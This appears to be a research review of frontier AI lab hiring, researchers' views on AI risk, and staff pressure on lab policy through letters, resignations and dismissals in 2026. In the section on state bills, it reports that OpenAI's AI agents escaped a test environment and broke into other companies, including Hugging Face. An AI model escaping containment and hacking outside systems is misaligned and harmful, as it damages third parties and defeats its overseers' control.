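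Amodei's request could put useful pressure on rivals, although his is the only account of its success. It is weaker evidence of why people join, because he makes it to recruits who have already mentioned a responsible practice, and those who joined for other reasons, such as the shares, are unlikely to write to OpenAI about them.

### Can an interview detect motives?

Applicants to Anthropic can now find out about the stock question in advance. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) suggests that candidates use Claude to research the company and practise their answers, but not during the interview. Some applicants pay an average of $4,600 for coaching, and current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic anonymously provide some of it.

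Interviewers can try to spot rehearsed answers. According to interviewing.io, these tend to be complete, tidy and emotionally flat, while a sincere candidate may start in the wrong place, correct themselves and admit uncertainty. But candidates who have read this description can use it to fake sincerity, for example by hesitating, mentioning a painful experience and disagreeing with Amodei about something.

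Honesty may count against applicants. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the candidate added. Most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune, but many of them would still support the decision that caused the loss. An interviewer who mistakes that unhappiness for opposition to the decision will reject some candid people and pass some who say what the company wants to hear.

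High pay can increase the share of successful applicants who came mainly for the money, even if the interview works fairly well. Suppose that 300 applicants care mainly about the mission and 100 mainly about money, and that the interview passes 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. Of the 280 who pass, 40 came for the money, or 14%. If the shares then soar and 700 people apply for the money instead of 100, the same interview passes 520 people, of whom 280, or 54%, came for the money. The numbers are invented, but they show how Amodei's worry could be justified even if the interviews got no worse.

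Josh Millet, whose company Criteria Corp sells hiring tests, thinks values interviews are worthwhile. He says in The State of AI that shared values predict who stays and who speaks up when doing so could hurt them. He has an obvious commercial interest, but he may be partly right. Preparing a believable account of a real moral conflict is harder than memorising an opinion about AI, especially when the interviewer keeps asking for details and can compare the story with what referees say. The interview may also change who applies. Someone who finds it embarrassing can take a similar salary elsewhere, and Schneider's theory of attraction would predict that many do.

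The interview could also matter after the recruit starts work. A person who has said they might lose their shares over safety has at least thought about it, and may find it harder to object if the company delays a model. But no Anthropic employee has faced anything like the situation in the question. The shares closed at around $105 on November 30, up more than 26% from the initial price of $83.

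### Moves between the labs

The best-known figures on staff moves come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire also measured retention, the share of recruits still at the company at the end of their second year.

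The data came from public LinkedIn profiles, which may have missing or wrong dates. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees, and it left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new. SignalFire (2026) did not update the ratios or the retention figures for individual labs.

Zeki Data, a British data company, has more recent numbers. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) reported the results for Fortune in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

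| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 | Not given |

In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for every one who left. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some of the other 40% started companies.

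### How size and growth distort the ratios

SignalFire did not say whether its 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 ratios adjust for the size of each company. Its phrase "times more likely" suggests that they do. But it also wrote that DeepMind's larger team made some of the difference unsurprising, which suggests that it only counted the people moving in each direction.

A simple count of moves between labs can be very misleading. If one lab has 4,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 2% of each lab's engineers move to the other every year, then 80 people leave the large lab for the small one and 20 move the other way. The ratio is 4 to 1, although an engineer at either lab is equally likely to move.

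Growth can widen the gap. If the small lab has twice as many vacancies for outsiders as the large one, it may be twice as easy to get into. And if half of the small lab's engineers joined too recently to be thinking of leaving, fewer people are available to move to the large one.

| Situation | From large lab to small | From small lab to large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same leaving rate at both | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
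| The large lab is also half as easy to join | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| Half the small lab's engineers are also too new to leave | 80 | 5 | 16 to 1 |

In this example, nobody has to prefer the small lab's values, or even its products, for the ratio to reach 16 to 1.

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and Mortensen's figures for OpenAI that December imply about 1,500, so OpenAI was not four times as large. Adjusting for those sizes would reduce the 8 to 1 ratio to about 5 to 1. Mortensen's count probably missed some people, and if OpenAI was really twice Anthropic's size, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1. Vacancies, recent arrivals and genuine preference would have to explain the sizeable difference that remains.

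Another distortion works in the opposite direction. DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to agreements that stop them joining a rival for six to twelve months, while it continues to pay them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Without those agreements, even more people might have moved to Anthropic.

Growth also affects Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures. If two labs each lose 10 of every 100 employees in a year, but one grows by 27% and the other by 152%, the first has to hire 37 people for every 100 it started with and the second 162. Their ratios would be 3.7 and 16.2, even though their staff were equally likely to leave. But growth doesn't explain the whole difference between labs. If Zeki's average growth rates also held in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21%.

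Retention is a better measure for this purpose, because it follows the same recruits over time and doesn't depend on how many people a company employs. SignalFire's figures work out to annual losses of about 11% of recruits at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind and 18% at OpenAI. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. If SignalFire traced 200 Anthropic recruits, for example, chance could easily shift the result by five percentage points.

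According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Most of them joined a small company before ChatGPT led to the most intense competition for staff. The recruits who worry Amodei came later, so the earlier group's high retention rate doesn't show whether his worry is justified.

Companies can also keep their engineers without a mission like Anthropic's. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) names Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that set the standard for keeping engineers.

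### Safety, shares or a winning product?

Jan Leike's move in 2024 is the clearest case of someone choosing Anthropic because of safety. He led a team at OpenAI that studied how to control very advanced AI until he resigned in May, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Before the end of the month he had almost the same job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a lab's record on safety might become more important in recruitment. Leike's account of his reasons is convincing because his work barely changed. But he was a safety researcher, and someone who makes training runs faster may have different priorities.

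SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to its culture, including autonomy for researchers, flexible working and little concern with job titles. It also cited the popularity of Anthropic's model Claude among software developers, since engineers like to work on products they use. It did not mention safety. These are an investor's interpretations, and SignalFire advises start-ups on recruitment, so it may look for lessons that other companies can copy.

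The DeepMind departures also suggest that safety explains only a small part of why people move. Five current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. None of these reasons concerns safety. Meta, which was known for its pay, attracted nearly as many DeepMind leavers as Anthropic did.

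Some of DeepMind's researchers wanted more freedom. Google had organised the lab more tightly around its Gemini models, and from 2025 it held back some papers on generative AI for six months. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Anthropic would be an odd choice for someone who wants to pursue their own questions, because its job adverts describe a single team working on "just a few large-scale research efforts". Starting a company makes more sense, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, did so in 2026 after nearly 13 years at DeepMind.

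People also follow their friends. After John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues who had worked with him on AlphaFold soon joined him. Counting these moves as three independent judgements about the two companies would exaggerate the evidence. Any ratio of staff moves has the same problem when the people moving know one another.

Amodei says that Anthropic's staff stayed even though he wouldn't match Meta's offers. This is some evidence that they cared about more than immediate pay. But they also kept shares that have since become extremely valuable, so someone who cared only about money might have stayed too. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly offered some researchers at least $20 million in extra equity and bonuses of more than $2 million to stop them leaving for a start-up founded by Ilya Sutskever.

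For some employees, the financial and moral reasons to join a lab overlap. Anthropic will match donations of shares one for one, up to 25% of an employee's grant, according to its *Shape how AI meets the world*. An effective altruist who planned to give away most of their wealth could therefore want a large stake for the same reason they wanted to work on safety. Asking that person to choose between the two motives would not reveal much.

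The share sale may make the motives easier to distinguish. New recruits can no longer hope to join before Anthropic goes public, and longer-serving staff will be able to sell their shares more easily. If the shares were the main attraction, applications should fall and more of the early employees should leave once they can sell freely. Rich employees might also leave because they no longer need a salary, so those who stay when they could afford to retire will be better evidence of motive than those who leave.

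## Do lab researchers see AI risk differently, and does hiring explain it?

Researchers at frontier labs take self-improving AI more seriously than academics do, and Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the American public does. The evidence that lab researchers also fear a catastrophe more is weaker. Hiring could explain much of the difference in expectations, because a workforce can change a great deal when people who already hold these expectations are even modestly more likely to join. But none of the studies below questioned the same researchers before and after they joined a lab, so any estimate of hiring's effect is a guess.

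### Expectations of progress

Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees whether they expected AI to automate AI research, and whether this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each system builds a better successor more quickly than the last. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. The interviewees at labs had all thought about such scenarios and described regular discussions of them at work. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

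One lab researcher said that even colleagues who don't believe in artificial general intelligence discuss it at work, whereas academics fear that raising the subject could lose them funding. Part of the gap between lab researchers and academics may therefore reflect what they feel free to say rather than what they believe.

The team's recruiting could distort the comparison in either direction. It found 15 participants through papers and workshops, many of them about self-improving AI, so the academics in the study had probably thought about the subject more than most academics. The lab researchers may have been unusual too. Some participants came through contacts made at MATS, and the study lists everyone at a lab as a "research scientist" without saying who worked on safety. If several did, the study may have compared safety researchers with academics more than lab researchers in general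 with academics.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample, but it compared Anthropic's staff with the public, not with academics. In August 2026, 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions. Both groups said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of the discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

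Staff and employed adults largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about its future, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the survey. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, measured in working time, while employed adults said 28%. When the survey team fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median staff member's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median employed adult's implied 5.4%.

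About a quarter of Anthropic's workforce took part in the survey, from every department, so many respondents were not researchers. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, but the team left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The public is also a poor comparison group, because Anthropic's employees differ from other Americans in education and occupation as well as employer. Software engineers at banks would have been a better one. The survey covered AI's abilities and economic effects, so it doesn't show whether staff fear a catastrophe.

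### Worry about catastrophe

Someone can expect rapid AI progress and also welcome it. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed American adults and AI experts in 2024 and found the experts far more positive than the public about AI, including its effect on jobs. Both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax.

Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics, but since only five participants did not call it such a risk, at least four of the nine academics did. Lab researchers also differed. One expected change to be gradual and easy to observe, and another thought that fixed limits on what AI may do could block useful progress.

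The largest survey about extinction from AI is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, a 15% response rate (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia.

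"Industry" in that survey covers researchers at any company, not just frontier labs, who had published at one of the six venues. They could have worked for a chipmaker, a bank or a carmaker. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 respondents came from industry and 100 of those worked at frontier labs. Even if all 100 had put the chance of extinction at 50%, the industry median would have been only about 56% of the way up the other 900 answers, instead of at their midpoint. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median could easily have stayed at 5%. The survey also missed lab researchers who had stopped publishing.

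*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) separated safety researchers from other respondents. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field, who also led the interview study, emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, "AGI" meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

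| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry answered much like academics, and the safety researchers disagreed with both. Judging by the averages, there were only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. If the pattern holds inside the labs, though, a lab's safety team may disagree with its other engineers more than the lab's staff as a whole disagree with academics. The results of any survey of lab staff would then depend heavily on which teams answered.

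### Does knowing more make people worry?

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from safety research. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Another term was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. People who knew this term were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

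Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with safety research more often than they disagree with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn its terms. Grace and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own survey. In that survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

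To test whether arguments change minds, Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Views hardly changed, whichever text people read. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had more effect, but reading for less than five minutes is a weak test.

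Kestin and Soares (2026) tested a longer exposure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience for about 50 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 attendees answered the same questions. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was both the speaker and an author of the study.

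The people who chose to attend Soares's Harvard talk were already more worried about AI than AI researchers were, and that difference was larger than the effect of the talk. Before the talk, the audience's average estimate was 34 percentage points above the 16.2% average that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in the 2023 survey. The talk raised it by about six points. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Among the attendees, who were all interested enough to come to a talk on AI risk, familiarity with the subject had no clear relationship with their estimates beforehand.

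### How hiring can change a group's views

Taking a job at a lab is a much bigger commitment than attending a talk, but the same kind of selection can occur. Suppose 10,000 people are qualified to do research at a lab, and 1,000 of them are very worried about AI. Each worried person has a 4% chance of joining, and everyone else has a 1% chance. The lab gets 40 worried recruits and 90 others. About 31% of its recruits are then very worried, compared with 10% of qualified people, although nobody has changed their mind.

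In general, if p is the share of qualified people who are worried and r is how many times as likely they are to join, the worried share of recruits is:

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, an r of 2 gives 18% and an r of 10 gives 53%.

Small differences at several stages of hiring can multiply. If worried people are twice as likely to apply, and worried applicants are twice as likely to get and accept an offer, then worried people are four times as likely to join. MATS's shortlisting showed a gap of that size at a single stage, between the applicants who agreed most and least with its ranking of AI risks. The gap is probably smaller for jobs outside safety research.

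Departures can strengthen or undo the effect. If half of the 40 worried recruits later resign in protest and only nine of the other 90 leave, the worried share falls from 31% to 20%.

People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a good reason to work at a lab, but people who think it will probably kill everyone may refuse to. Selection could therefore produce a staff who nearly all expect rapid progress but are only moderately worried about it.

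### Selection or socialisation?

Selection alone could just about explain the 91% figure at Anthropic. The company recruits from a much narrower group than the general public. If 70% of that group already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, they would need to be only a little over four times as likely to join as the rest. If Anthropic had hired from the general public, the ratio would have to be about 16, which is hard to believe. Even so, many members of the public have strong expectations. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 10% of the adults surveyed had views in line with the most extreme of the company's economic scenarios.

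Socialisation could produce the same numbers as selection. If the imaginary lab had hired its 130 recruits without regard to their views, 13 of them would have been very worried when they arrived. If another 27 became very worried during their first year, the lab would again have 40, or 31%. A survey at the end of the year would give the same result in both cases. Field and colleagues' participants generally said that their colleagues saw the risks much as they did, a similarity that either process would produce.

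Anthropic has grown so quickly that, by the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate, half of its employees have been there for less than about nine months. Only 9% of the staff who answered did not expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Even if all of these doubters were in the newer half, 82% of that half must have expected one, assuming that newer and older staff were equally likely to respond. So if colleagues persuaded them, it happened within months. More probably, most recruits already held the belief when they arrived, or formed it soon after they began using the company's models every day.

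### Inside experience and money

Sacher and colleagues think staff expect more because their experience of what AI can do has been different. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

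The two groups also seem to reason similarly about the economy. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that lab staff differ in their beliefs about AI's abilities, not in how they think those abilities would affect jobs.

However, the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had hired people who already expected a lot from AI. The difference in time saved may also come from the kind of work people do, since Anthropic employs many programmers and AI is particularly good at programming. Comparing Anthropic's programmers with programmers at other companies who use the same tools would show how much of the gap remains.

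Secret knowledge may shape lab researchers' views of AI less than everyday use does. If unreleased models had been the main influence on Anthropic's staff, we would expect them to rate AI's current abilities much higher than the public did. They didn't, although they may have been rating only publicly available models. The lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also talked about having watched AI improve for years, not about a hidden breakthrough.

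The public's expectations may be moving closer to the staff's. 박 reports that 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, up from 39% in August. If the public's figure keeps rising towards the staff's, the staff will look less like a self-selected group of enthusiasts and more like people who noticed the trend early.

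Working inside a lab doesn't always make people overconfident about AI progress. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad project, at first thought a gold medal in 2025 was very unlikely. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached gold-medal level more than a decade sooner than outside forecasters had predicted in 2021.

Financial interest is harder to test, because none of these studies reports how many shares people owned. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations. An employee speaking anonymously has much less reason to exaggerate than a company raising money. People who own shares in an AI company should also have a motive to play down the dangers, yet the participants who seemed least concerned were mostly academics. However, shareholders could also benefit from calling a product dangerous, because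 it makes the product sound powerful.

Even if employees with more shares were more optimistic, the money might not have changed their minds, since optimists have more reason to accept shares and keep them. A better test would compare people in the same job who joined a few months apart, before and after a sharp rise in the company's value. Their wealth would differ greatly for reasons that had little to do with their beliefs.

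### Physicists, medallists and effective altruists

None of these studies shows whether physicists, olympiad medallists or effective altruists see AI risk differently from their colleagues. Field and colleagues began each interview by asking what had brought the person to their research, but they grouped their results by type of employer. Grace and colleagues compared people by workplace, region of education, experience and citation count, but not by degree subject. Field's questions about safety terms come closest to measuring contact with effective altruism, but people can easily learn those terms without meeting an effective altruist.

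Some evidence suggests that views on AI risk vary with where people studied. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median 10% probability of extinction, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than others did. This could affect opinion at American labs, because many AI researchers in the United States took their first degrees in China or India.

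But participants who knew China's AI research community described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion to Field and colleagues, and a professor there said that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to build applications and make money. These are a few people's impressions, and "Asia" covers many countries besides China, so they don't necessarily contradict the survey.

Gender may also affect researchers' views. Pew Research Center found that male AI experts were more optimistic about AI than female experts. The effect on opinion at the labs is unknown because there are no reliable figures on how many women do research there.

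A survey that recorded people's degrees could still mislead if it combined answers from different labs. Suppose two labs have 100 researchers each. The first has 40 physicists, and half of its researchers are very worried, whether or not they studied physics. The second has 10 physicists, and a fifth of each group is very worried. Across the two labs, 44% of physicists would be very worried, compared with 32% of other researchers, even though physics made no difference at either lab. Something similar could easily happen in practice, because Anthropic was founded by people who cared about safety and happened to know a lot of physicists. A useful survey would compare people at the same lab, and preferably on the same team.

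### A study that could separate the causes

A study that followed researchers from before they applied to a lab until after they left would need a comparison group of similar people who stayed in universities, because news about AI changes everyone's views. Suppose the share of recruits who expect AI to automate AI research rises from 60% before they apply to 85% a year after they join, while the share among the academics rises from 40% to 55% over the same period. Of the final gap of 30 percentage points, 20 existed before the recruits applied and so came from selection, and the other 10 came from something about working at the lab.

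To find out what that something was, researchers would have to record when each person gained access to unreleased models, which team they joined and how much equity they received. They would also have to ask separate questions about the speed of progress and the danger, and note each person's degree, contest record and contact with effective altruism. An outside body would need to keep the answers confidential, since applicants who thought a lab might see them would have a reason to write what it wanted to hear. If 60% of 200 recruits gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the study could detect only large changes.

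MATS could run a cheaper version, because it already asks applicants to rank the risks from AI. It could ask them again a few years later and compare those who joined labs with those who went elsewhere, including applicants it rejected. This would cover only people interested in safety, but it would record their views before they were hired.

Professors on leave at the labs offer another way to study why expectations change. Those who return to their universities will lose access to unreleased models and daily contact with lab colleagues, but some may keep their shares. If those who kept their shares went back to their earlier expectations, money could hardly have been the main reason for the change.

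## How do researchers' safety views affect what their companies do?

In 2026, researchers at frontier labs used open letters, public resignations and internal arguments to press their employers for more caution and more regulation. They had the most success at OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million political donation that staff had criticised. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week. In most other cases, company leaders either said they agreed with their staff or had their own reasons to change course, so it is hard to tell how much difference the researchers made.

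### Why executives listen

A threat to resign works best when the employee can afford to leave and the company can't easily replace them. The best AI researchers are so scarce that competition pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, as Curi reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). A researcher who leaves may also join a competitor. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

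Not everyone at a lab has this power. A researcher who has sold shares worth millions can resign without worrying about money. A recent recruit may not own any shares yet, and a recruit from abroad may need the job to stay in the country. People who train models may have more leverage than safety researchers, because the company would have no new models to sell without them. Staff can use their leverage for causes other than safety, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

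### Protests before July 2026

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter, asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke publicly about AI's risks. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety researchers and dissolved one of its best-known safety teams.

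More people issued public warnings when they left in February 2026. The former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team wrote that "the world is in peril" (CNN, 2026). Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Staff also organised over military uses of AI. Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that employees of those two companies responded by jointly calling for limits. They argued that the government could divide the companies only if none of them knew where the others stood. Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal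 with the department.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted labs and countries to be able to slow down together if necessary, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

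More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but this is weak evidence that staff changed company policy, because the people who set the policy were among the signatories. Anthropic had also argued in research published in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development.

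The careful wording let people with different opinions sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces comments from the site. An OpenAI employee who works on pretraining was "quite afraid" of any future without a negotiated slowdown soon. An Anthropic employee thought the current pace was not yet dangerous, and a Google researcher warned that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Nate Soares, who did not work at a lab, thought the statement understated the danger. A signature therefore shows that someone wanted the option of slowing down, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

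### How many staff signed?

On the evening the letter appeared, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories with the number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

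The figure for Google is especially doubtful because some signatories worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, but the LinkedIn total is far too small to cover all of Google. The LinkedIn total for OpenAI is more than twice the 4,500 employees that Engadget reported in 2026. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, which would be 4% of the LinkedIn total or 9% of Engadget's.

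The share among researchers was probably higher, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it. The signatories included a recruiter, an account executive and others who don't do research. If half of the 394 signatories at OpenAI were researchers, and the research group still had the 500 people Mark Chen described in 2025, then 39% of the group signed. If the group had doubled in size, the share was about 20%.

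People who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or preferred to stay out of it. Of the 1,134 signatories that akrolsmir recorded on the first day, 267 (almost a quarter) were anonymous. Since the request was so mild and the list included senior executives, this suggests that some signatories were nervous about their employers' reaction or about publicity.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

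Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on making models more capable, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic only in May 2026, and signed the July letter. In posts on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

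Two senior colleagues backed him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

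Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so his behaviour is poorly explained by critics' frequent claim that such warnings are a way to make AI companies look powerful and raise their value. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed its plans because of Coxon. His colleagues' open support suggests that the company tolerates a good deal of dissent. But Coxon has said that staff could politely tell one another they were about to lead the world to destruction, and then end the video call. An employer can allow such conversations without giving anyone the power to stop a project.

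### State bills and Brockman's donation

OpenAI also changed its approach to regulation in 2026. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

OpenAI acknowledged a lot of internal debate, but said its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how fast the technology was advancing. The timing offers some support for this. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and he later said the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs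 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But the breach alarmed OpenAI's staff as well as its executives, so both accounts could be true. Politics had also changed. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cited recent reports of AI agents hacking companies as a warning. Sources close to the labs told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. A company with that aim might support a bill even if none of its researchers cared about it.

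The evidence of staff influence is better for Brockman's donation. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). They had given half of it when some OpenAI researchers began to criticise the group openly. News emerged at the end of September that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to pay the rest because it had become "so much of a distraction" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

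*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal messages. The account begins on June 1, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed employees a draft blog post about the company's views on policy and politics. OpenAI didn't disclose the Hugging Face breach until seven weeks later, so the breach can't have started the argument. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm attributed Brockman's retreat to fear of losing staff to Anthropic. This is plausible, though Brockman's own remark shows only that he had come to think the donation was more trouble than it was worth.

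It was also an easy concession, because the money was Brockman's own and keeping it did not delay a model or lose OpenAI any customers. Staff who wanted the company to stop a training run would be asking for a much larger concession.

Some officials think the researchers already have too much influence. Policymakers in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one time and support it at another. One person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to a voluntary safety agreement it had just signed. The complaint is some evidence that staff pressure works, since it comes from people who dislike the result. However, those people may not know what happened inside the company.

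### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. All three worked on safety and had posted regularly about it in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in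 dispute over AI risks* (2026).

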